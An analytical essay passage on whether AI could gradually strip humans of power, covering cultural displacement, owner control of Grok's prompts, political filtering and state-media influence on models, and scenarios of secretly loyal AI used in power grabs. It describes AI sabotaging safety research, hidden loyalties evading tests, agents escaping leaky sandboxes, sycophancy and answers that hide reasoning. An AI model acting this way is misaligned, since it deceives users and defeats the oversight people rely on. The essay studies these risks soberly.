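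Kokotajlo expected ideologies to use these tools on outsiders and on their own followers, which would make them better at recruiting and harder to leave. The balance between ideologies might not change if all of them had equally good tools, but larger movements have more money and more data about people, so they would build better tools and grow larger still. Central control of the tools would also prevent splits. He therefore predicted fewer and more powerful ideologies. He did not expect AI to drive the world insane, because he thought the tools would improve gradually and defences would improve too. Instead, he expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that societies would become somewhat worse at working out what is true. He thought even this would be serious, because it would also make them worse at noticing problems with AI.

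The experiments published since then support his expectation of gradual progress. They give less support to his idea that large amounts of personal data would make persuasion much more effective, since personal information added very little in Hackenburg's experiments. His prediction about the number of ideologies could also turn out to be wrong. A movement that controlled its own chatbot could keep its members in line, but a sycophantic assistant that confirms each user's private theory encourages very many tiny ideologies. Which happens probably depends on whether people get their AI from a movement or from a company that wants to please everybody.

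Sahoo's paper *Memetic Capture* describes three ways AI could replace people in culture altogether. In "production displacement", AI makes stories, music and analysis so cheaply that human authors lose their audience and their income. In "selection displacement", programs select which works reach people. In "participation displacement", which Sahoo considers the most profound, people talk things over with AI instead of with each other. A teenager who argues with friends about whether it is wrong to eat meat picks up their reasons and gives them some of her own. If she argues with a chatbot instead, her friends never hear her reasons, and human experience has less influence on what people come to value.

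The first two mechanisms correspond to the writing and selecting in premise 2. AI's share of these is growing, but people still do much of both. Evidence for the third mechanism is weaker. The study that found heavy ChatGPT users socialised less with other people could not determine whether the chatbot was the cause.

Sahoo's most important claim is that cultural displacement goes unnoticed. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but culture forms the preferences by which they judge whether anything is wrong. People whose tastes had adapted to machine-made culture might say, correctly, that they were getting exactly what they wanted. Sahoo exaggerates the contrast, because political influence can also disappear without anyone noticing, as the emperor Tiberius found on Capri. But the point explains why satisfaction surveys would be a bad way to look for this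 kind of loss.

### Jobs, taxes and votes

If AI took over culture alone, people could use their money and their votes to protect human writers and musicians. Kulveit and his co-authors expect this defence to fail because the economy and the state would be changing at the same time. A company replaces its staff with AI to save money. It can then spend the savings on lobbying for favourable laws and on campaigns that present automation as progress. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it depends less on whether ordinary people have work. As people lose income, they also lose influence over what companies produce, including films, news and chatbots. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

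Their precedent for the state is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly off oil or another natural resource. Such a government can pay its soldiers without taxing its citizens, and many listen to their citizens very little. Norway is one exception. It was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its taxpayers, at least for half a century.

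Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. They vote in large numbers, and workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Votes and affection can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in societies that still need other people's labour, and their votes count because soldiers, police officers and officials carry out the decisions of elected governments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Kulveit, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the link between taxation and representation matters less than people's power to strike or rebel, which automation would weaken.

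In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud suggested that if people's only income came from the government, they could get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments to their own group, and many would become full-time activists. They might also have to compete with AI for sympathy. The resources that support one human could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed kinder and more deserving, and people might come to regard keeping a "legacy human" as wasteful. This is the most speculative part of the thesis, but it illustrates how a change in culture could remove the protection that pensioners enjoy today.

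Humans could start losing influence long before AI works without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If an advertising agency's staff approve whatever their AI proposes, and the agency wins clients because it is faster and cheaper, its rivals have to adopt the same methods. The industry's work then increasingly reflects AI's judgement, even though every agency still employs people and keeps all its legal authority.

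### Whether a loyal AI would warn people

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has so far stayed within the range that keeps people productive and alive, and that this constraint will disappear when nobody needs human labour. But he asks why anyone would let the process run to its end if they had an honest AI. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask it where their competition was leading, learn that they were about to lose control, and agree to stop. Duvenaud partly accepts this objection. In an online discussion, he credited Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that AIs loyal to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem themselves. He concluded that gradual disempowerment might be a subset or an extension of the problem of making AI do what people want.

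Davidson also doubts that AI could stay half loyal for long. He argues that developers would have millions of AI systems researching how to make AI more trustworthy. If these systems were already reasonably trustworthy, their work would reduce the problem. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an AI with its own goals, which is the other form of premise 4.

Competition may make warnings about losing control useless. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments that keep humans in charge of decisions will lose to those that do not. Two firms might use the same AI, for example. One tells it to win as many customers as possible, and the other gives it the same goal but requires a manager's approval for every decision. The second firm can never do better than the first, because the first is allowed to do everything the second is. If the AI decides in seconds and approval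 takes days, the second firm will do much worse. Even if its AI explains all this honestly, its managers may still have to choose between giving up control and losing the business.

However, the second firm can probably survive if approval costs it only 1% of its revenue, and a national law requiring every firm to get approval would remove the disadvantage within that country. Davidson thinks such coordination would be fairly easy, since few companies and countries lead in AI and truthful AI could help them negotiate. Mowshowitz thinks it would be harder than agreeing to stop developing AI, which nobody has managed to do. His view is probably more plausible for ordinary businesses, since there are millions of them, and Davidson's for the few governments and companies that build the most capable systems.

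Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the thesis he could. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them. People find reasons to approve of whatever gives them an advantage over others, including letting AI systems spend resources on the AIs' own pointless projects. The minority who still want the truth shrinks, and everybody else takes their warnings as insults. Eventually, people have to use AIs that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes and give their users the rest. Nobody rebels, and truthful AI was possible all along, but too few people wanted to buy it.

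Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. He argued that an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this habit might carry over to other questions. The companies' own employees would also want honest advice. He guessed that all humans losing power to AI that does what people want is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. Users gave higher ratings to potentially harmful conversations with Claude, which gives some support to the part of the argument about flattery.

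Kulveit replied to Davidson by asking whom the AI would be loyal to. He argued that an AI in a ministry would serve the ministry, which the minister already partly serves. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which goes back to officials who collected customs duties in about the thirteenth century. The king once had a great deal of control over those duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he kept some formal authority after losing real authority.

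A reader objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and James II was driven from the throne. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to those who refused. The reader thought a closer parallel would be AI seizing some countries by force and the rest then surrendering. The history fits that objection better, but Kulveit's example still shows that an institution can keep acting in someone's name for centuries after that person stops directing it.

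### Who chooses what spreads

Davidson's other objection is that even if AI makes most films, songs and news, people will decide which to consume and pay for, provided they still have money. Some will fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are doing well. *Technohybridism* (2026) likewise describes machine-made language as raw material from which people and institutions still select. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people also choose among AI systems, so human preferences influence how those systems behave.

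In the worked example, this means that *m* depends partly on people. If customers abandoned assistants that promoted the idea and companies retrained those assistants, *m* might fall from 1.3 to 1.05, and machines would then have to handle more than 80% of transmission before the idea could spread. This is a strong objection to any version of the thesis in which machine tastes develop unchecked. But customers can push back only against what they notice and dislike. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in 2025 because users were fond of it, whether or not it was good for them.

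Kulveit replied that Davidson treats people's preferences as given, although culture shapes them. Whoever makes most of the culture therefore influences what people will want to buy. He added that cultural influence does not require money. According to Kulveit, people in India and Pakistan who make a living from anonymous posts influence right-wing debate in the United States, and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are.

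The reader who had brought up the executions answered that the French court read Voltaire, although he mocked the aristocracy, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. If supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems that produce content, that content might still be about as entertaining as the rest, and people would choose the side they found more appealing. This works as long as both kinds of content reach people. If recommendation programs or personal assistants choose what each person sees, content from the 1% may go unread even if it is just as witty.

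Choices that are sensible for each person may also leave the group worse off. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) presents a formal model in which people can use AI either to replace their own skills or to improve them. Replacing skills is easier for each person, so everyone in a single well-mixed population ends up doing it. Changing how people learn from one another affects only how long this takes. Once it happens, people have less variety to learn from, and their culture improves more slowly. If people can also copy the habits of more successful groups, using AI to improve skills can become the dominant practice instead.

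This is the old guardrail at the level of whole societies. Groups that adopt a damaging practice fall behind, and others learn from their mistake. But this works only if some groups do things differently, and there would be little to compare if almost everyone used the same few assistants. Sahoo similarly argues for cultural diversity, comparing it to biodiversity, because a single culture that went wrong would have no healthy culture to copy.

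### Whether anything could refute the thesis

Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" No one planned the Industrial Revolution or the spread of English, so it is unclear what people would be losing. Mowshowitz answers that humans never steered history together, but their combined decisions did more than anything else to determine its course, and institutions that failed them badly enough eventually broke down. Cowen also expected AI systems to compete with one another instead of uniting against humans. But the thesis is that this competition would itself erode human influence, even if the systems never united.

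Jedlička criticises the thesis for including only feedback that makes things worse. In Kulveit's account, lost jobs lead to lost votes, which lead to more lost jobs, and nobody effectively fights back. Jedlička points out that new technology has often met with organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Predictions can also change what happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might similarly produce a movement that prevents it. These examples make an unopposed decline less plausible, but they don't show that opposition would succeed. The screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract, but the machine-breakers failed to stop the machines.

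It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis. If people protest against AI, its supporters can say the process is still at an early stage. If people are content, Sahoo argues, culture may already have changed what they want. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even within the military, the concept still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but notes that assigning it requires judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Kulveit's group made measuring disempowerment a research priority, including how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them and how to find the point beyond which people could no longer recover their influence.

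The thesis makes one prediction that researchers could test fairly soon. If institutions serve people partly because they need them, an institution that comes to need fewer people should gradually serve them less well. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so researchers could compare tax offices, courts and welfare agencies that automated early with similar ones that automated late. They could check whether citizens' appeals still succeed as often, whether officials can still explain a decision, and whether a newly elected government can still change what the agency does. If the early adopters did just as well on all these measures after several years, the thesis would have failed the test.

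## Whether the owners of AI would hold the power instead

Premise 4 fails if the people who own AI keep control of it. Companies train the models, write their instructions and can switch them off, and governments can order companies to do any of these things. Some people would then lose power to others, but humans would remain dominant.

American politicians and journalists already argue about whose politics AI's owners build into its answers. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major AI model of building in progressive and secular views, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that the one owner who has been caught building political views into a model's answers is Elon Musk. Both hold people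 responsible rather than the AI itself.

Harari has also described the danger that AI's owners would hold the power. *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023) records his debate with Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Meta at the time. Harari imagined an assistant that serves its user well 95% of the time and occasionally turns the user's politics in "the direction it was given by the people who built and operated it."

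### Grok's instructions in 2025

An owner can change a chatbot's answers most quickly by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An edit takes minutes and affects all users at once. Retraining the model takes longer and costs more, but it can change behavior that instructions don't affect.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the system prompts of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". The company removed the instruction after people pointed it out.

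On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and promised more checks, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

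The best-known case followed in July. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points out that Grok's answer was correct. On Sunday 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and recommending Hitler as the man to deal with Jews. xAI removed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims that day, and Grok stopped posting text.

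xAI later gave a different cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which affected Grok for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

The New York Times put the same 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts that xAI had used, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, answered much more neutrally. This is good evidence that the prompts caused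 most of the slant.

When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his main concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). An owner who can change a chatbot's answers overnight has power over what its users read.

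### Who is responsible

Calling AI an alien agent can hide the people responsible for it. People wrote Grok's instructions, released them without enough testing, and connected the model to a social network where it could post in public. In 2025, xAI attributed problems with Grok to a new employee, an unauthorised change, old code and a model that was too eager to please its users. None of these explanations cited decisions by the company's leaders. Critics who see AI as a social technology would look for those decisions first.

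These critics are right about who is to blame, but that doesn't show who has the power. In many countries, a dog's owner has to pay damages when it bites someone, even though the dog decided whom to bite. Similarly, a law can hold an AI company liable however independently its product behaves.

Harari asked leaders in Davos about recognising AIs as legal persons. Doing so would increase the risk of misplaced blame, because a company might tell people harmed by its chatbot to sue the chatbot, which might own almost nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well.

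### Political filtering in Chinese models

In China, the state sets limits on AI content and companies must enforce them. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A service must also register with the authorities before public launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to the research institute CEIAS.

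Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it.

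A high refusal rate might still come from general caution, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that differed only in the country. Chinese models refused requests about China more often than the same requests about a foreign or fictional place. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the planned action was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

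Liu's group cannot prove that regulation caused the pattern, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and design. The match is also imperfect, since the models refused some criticism that had little potential to mobilise anyone, and the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice when a model leaves information out of its answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the answers and found the largest discrepancies on politically sensitive questions. Critical or factual material in the reasoning was sometimes replaced in the answer by wording closer to the official line. Someone who read only the answer would have no reason to suspect that anything had been left out.

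The filtering of a Chinese company's own chatbot fits the objection to premise 4 well, since officials set the limits and can punish a company that ignores them. But Liu and colleagues also found the difference between China and other countries in models that anyone can download. If a Brazilian firm builds a homework app on such a model, pupils who use it may encounter restrictions that nobody in Beijing intended for Brazil and nobody at the firm knows about. People made those restrictions, but perhaps no one is directing their effect on the pupils.

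### Influencing a model that someone else owns

States can also influence models that they neither own nor regulate, because developers train models on text from the internet. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from Chinese state media. They took about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and almost 200,000 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, then searched a large public collection of training data for long passages that matched these articles.

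Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would leave most of the material in the collection.

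Waight's team tested the effect of such text by training an open model, Llama 2, on more of it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

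The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when answering in its language rather than in English. The comparison alone can't establish the cause, but the training experiment makes state media a likely one. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom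 and pro-government answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, but they warn that governments could start to use it deliberately. Some pro-Russian groups already appear to be trying. A group of websites known as the Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, and several researchers suspect that the articles are meant for chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found such claims in only 5% of answers, and concluded that chatbots relied on these sites mainly where better sources were missing. The network's influence therefore seems to depend heavily on what people ask.

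Planting text gives a government some influence over a foreign chatbot, but much less control than Musk has over Grok. The government can't decide which articles a developer in California will use, or withdraw them once a model has been trained on them. OpenAI presumably never wanted ChatGPT to describe the Communist Party more favorably in Chinese. People's actions explain this slant, but neither the government nor the company chose it.

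### A small group with loyal machines

Owners might use AI to take over a country. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a very small group could do this. Such a group would normally need soldiers, officials and broadcasters, any of whom might refuse to help or might warn someone. AI that is more capable than humans could replace these people.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that then pass their tests and are deployed in the army or a ministry. Or a few people could keep the best AI for persuasion, strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

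A model secretly loyal to its maker could answer a hundred thousand questions honestly and distort its answers only to the few on which its maker's power depended. Users would have good reason to trust it, and an ordinary test would probably miss the distorted answers.

Grok 4 is a mild and probably accidental example of a model deferring to its owner. According to xAI, when users asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI treated this as a fault and in July 2025 added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis" instead (both quoted in Willison 2025). Users had been able to see some of the searches, but they could not have seen a loyalty trained into the model.

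This research is about future AI. The persuasion experiments don't suggest that anyone could persuade a whole nation to accept a coup, but a conspirator who controlled the army's reports might need to mislead only a few generals. Davidson's group recommends that outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties, that several institutions share access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

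LeCun argued for openness in his debate with Harari. He said that many people would have to build and check future AI together, as they do with Wikipedia, and that no single company should own it. Openness would make it easier to replace a bad model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a model's bias, as the downloadable Chinese models show.

### When owners depend on their own machines

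An owner needs to know what an AI is doing in order to control it. If the owner learns this from the AI itself, he may keep only the formal right to decide, as Tiberius did once Sejanus controlled his letters. A dictator who replaced generals and clerks with loyal machines would be especially exposed, because the people he removed for fear they might disobey could also have told him that the machines were no longer doing what he wanted. A human seizure of power could in this way make a later loss of human control more likely.

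Companies already use AI to check AI, because no staff could read a billion conversations. Anthropic reported a score of 94% for Claude's political even-handedness on its own test (Fortune, 2026). Independent researchers have the same difficulty. In their comparison of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers from OpenAI's models and Claude Opus to judge answers from Anthropic's. They used human judges for part of their work on China, and a company could do the same with a sample of its conversations. So far, owners rely on AI for this to save money, and they could stop if they had to.

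Owners also often fail to get the answers they want. Grok repeatedly contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. After the Hitler posts, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. He hoped a newly trained model would do better.

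Models still lean politically after two years of development. In October 2026, a team led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Few voters ask in this way, and a forced choice exaggerates a slight preference, since a model that leans slightly to one side in every race will always pick that side.

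Grok's choices depended largely on its search results, which included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and material from X, Musk's own network, in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without access to the web, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The study doesn't show whether anyone at xAI wanted those sources to have so much influence. OpenAI had even less obvious reason to want its model to favour Democrats while Republicans held the White House.

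Musk's trouble with Grok shows that owners can't always get the output they want from an AI, but unpredictable answers don't by themselves transfer power to it. An owner can lose control of something without that thing gaining power, as when a chemical company spills poison into a river. For premise 4 to hold, the AI's output would also have to determine what happens to people in ways that its owner could no longer reverse.

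Competition could cause owners to lose control to AI if, as Mowshowitz argues, companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not. It can also leave owners less time for testing. xAI launched Grok 4 within days of Grok's posts about Hitler, and the new model turned out to look up its owner's opinions. More testing might have revealed this before the launch, but the delay would have given rivals more time.

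### Three questions for telling the cases apart

Three questions help decide whether people hold the power in a given case. Who can change what the system produces? Who understands how its output affects people without relying on the system's own explanation? Who can stop it with consequences they would be willing to accept?

If one group can stop an AI system, change it and get explanations of what it does, that group holds the power, however clever the system is. Humans have lost control if nobody can do any of these things, even if the system has no goals of its own. When these abilities are split between groups, so is the power. The ability to stop the system then matters most, because people who have it can threaten to use it unless they get the changes and explanations they demand.

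In July 2025, xAI clearly had the power to change Grok. The company altered the prompt several times in ten days and moved many answers in the direction Musk wanted, though some went the other way. xAI did badly on the question about understanding, because it failed to foresee the Hitler posts. The Times could measure how the answers changed but not whether readers changed their minds. Stopping Grok was easy. Its text replies ended within a day and no hospital or tax office had to close, though xAI faced bad publicity, a partial block in Turkey and a threatened complaint from Poland. By this test xAI held the power, although it used it clumsily, so Grok is an example of control by owners and does not support premise 4.

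Suppose a government receives all its reports through one AI system, supplied by a private company. The system reads the data from every ministry, hospital and embassy, and writes the summaries that the cabinet discusses each morning. It has done this well for ten years, and the government long ago dismissed the statisticians and analysts who used to do the work.

The ministers can order changes. If they ask for more weight on rural poverty, the next summary will include more about it, but they can't tell whether the summary is fair, because everything they know about rural poverty comes from the same system. They also have the legal right to switch the system off, but hardly any government would do so, because it would no longer know how many hospital beds were free or whether the army had been paid, and training new analysts would take years.

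Who holds the power depends on whether the supplier can control the system. If its engineers can adjust the summaries and have independent data on the results, they could steer the cabinet, and the country would have unelected human rulers. But if the engineers also rely on the system to test itself, and the company would collapse without it, no human may be able to correct it. Premise 4 would then hold in that country even without a rebellion, and perhaps even if every sentence the system wrote were true.

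The government could avoid much of this at fairly low cost. Suppose it keeps enough inspectors to check 200 randomly chosen reports a year against what they find on their own visits to hospitals, barracks and farms. If 2% of all reports are seriously wrong, the chance that all 200 are sound is 0.98 to the 200th power, or under 2%, so the inspectors will almost certainly find an error. If only one report in a thousand is wrong, their chance of finding an error falls to 18%. They would have to concentrate on the most important reports, and the system must not know in advance which ones they will check. Even then, they could miss a summary that gave only correct figures but left out the most important one. The government would also need a second supplier or enough trained staff to keep the country running if it used its right to switch the system off.

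## Whether people would notice and correct a loss of control

A government that gets all its reports from one AI system could still recover if its ministers realised what had happened and had time to train new analysts. According to premise 5, people would not manage this in time. Harari and Yann LeCun disagreed about this in their 2023 debate in Le Point, recorded by Grallet and Pons. LeCun said that people adapt to new technology and redesign systems that do harm, and he expected many open AI assistants to check one another. Harari answered that societies learn slowly and can't undo some of their errors. Gesikowski's *AI* (2023) quotes him as saying, "In history, transitions are dangerous," by which he meant that many people may suffer along the way even if things turn out well.

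Harari made a similar case that May to Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, Harari said that humanity might get no second chance after a failed experiment with AI, and that democracies have the advantage of being able to correct their mistakes.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he was not worried by recent incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought the agents had done what people asked them to do and the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky, and he called such incidents "totally preventable".

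On control of information, though, LeCun sounds a lot like Harari. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that people with a question already ask an AI assistant instead of going to a primary source. He expects assistants to mediate everything people learn, and thinks this would be very dangerous for democracy if the assistants came from a handful of companies. So he accepts much of premise 2 and fears what the owners might do, but he doesn't expect the machines themselves to end up in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says "we will still be their boss" even if AI becomes better at research than scientists are.

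### Harms that people can see

At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun said that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He is mostly right about spam, because people recognise an unwanted advertisement at a glance and each report gives the filter another example to learn from. His claim is weaker for scams. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, and the victim of a convincing scam notices only once the money has gone. The mortgage customer who hears three of ten relevant facts may never notice that the other seven are missing.

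Self-driving cars show how well correction can work when the harm is visible. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permit within weeks, even though Cruise had at first left the dragging out of its account. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. The case involved an injured woman, a video, and a regulator with the power to take the cars off the road.

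LeCun went further at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, arguing that people would not build unsafe AI. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* replied that experts have often been certain their inventions were safe until people died. This is fair, but those deaths also led engineers to change the designs, so Premise 5 depends on a harm that is hard to see even after it has happened.

Leaded petrol did that kind of harm. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and doctors warned against it within a few years. For the next four decades, most of the research on its effects came from scientists paid by the industry, chiefly Robert Kehoe, who maintained that the lead in people's bodies was natural. The geochemist Clair Patterson had dated the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, which required keeping lead from his surroundings out of the samples. In 1965 he argued that people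 carried far more lead than was natural. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Parents could not see that lead in exhaust fumes was lowering their children's IQ by a few points. The loss showed up only in statistics, and for a long time the companies that caused it also produced most of the evidence about it. An AI adviser that moved everyone's opinions slightly in one direction would be similar. But people corrected the mistake over lead after about seventy years, and cars ran well without it. That counts against the most pessimistic version of premise 5, in which a society never finds out.

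Patterson could compare modern lead levels with those in old ice from Greenland. Researchers studying how AI affects people's beliefs will also need a baseline, but people who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find. Researchers can still study texts from before 2022, but they can learn little from them about what today's teenagers would have thought without AI. At Davos, Harari called the upbringing of children by AI "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history," according to Digital Watch. If nearly all children are part of that experiment, researchers will have no control group to compare them with.

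### What it took to correct the printing press

LeCun's favourite precedent for AI is the printing press. In his UN speech he said that restricting access to AI for security reasons would be like restricting printing in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". At VivaTech he credited the press with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism.

Harari uses the same example in *Nexus* to make the opposite point. One of the early successes of print was *The Hammer of the Witches*, a manual from the 1480s that explained how to recognise witches and kill them. Witch-hunters killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people in early modern Europe. Copernicus's 1543 book on the movement of the planets did not sell out its first printing of 400 copies. Harari concludes that modern science needed more than print to circulate information; it also needed academies, journals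 and other institutions that reward people for finding mistakes, including their own. He calls these **self-correcting mechanisms**.

One of his examples is Dan Shechtman, an Israeli chemist who in 1982 saw a crystal with a pattern that was impossible according to the textbooks. His colleagues ridiculed him, and the double Nobel laureate Linus Pauling attacked him for years. But other laboratories could repeat the work, journals published it, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

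LeCun admires this process too. "The whole process of science is to prevent you from fooling yourself," he told Manyika, and he argued that a laboratory that keeps its results secret loses the people who would have spotted its errors. The two men trust much the same institutions and disagree mainly about time. More than two centuries, including a great deal of religious war, passed between Gutenberg's press and the Enlightenment. Someone looking back from today can call that a success, but Harari is thinking of the people who lived through it, and of what would have happened if they had not been able to start again.

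Unlike leaded petrol, AI is also helping to run the tools that a society would use to correct it. Courts, journals and parliaments correct mistakes by reading, writing and arguing. If scientists let a chatbot write their peer reviews, as some already do, the same system may make an error and then fail to catch it.

### Two investigators with opposite aims

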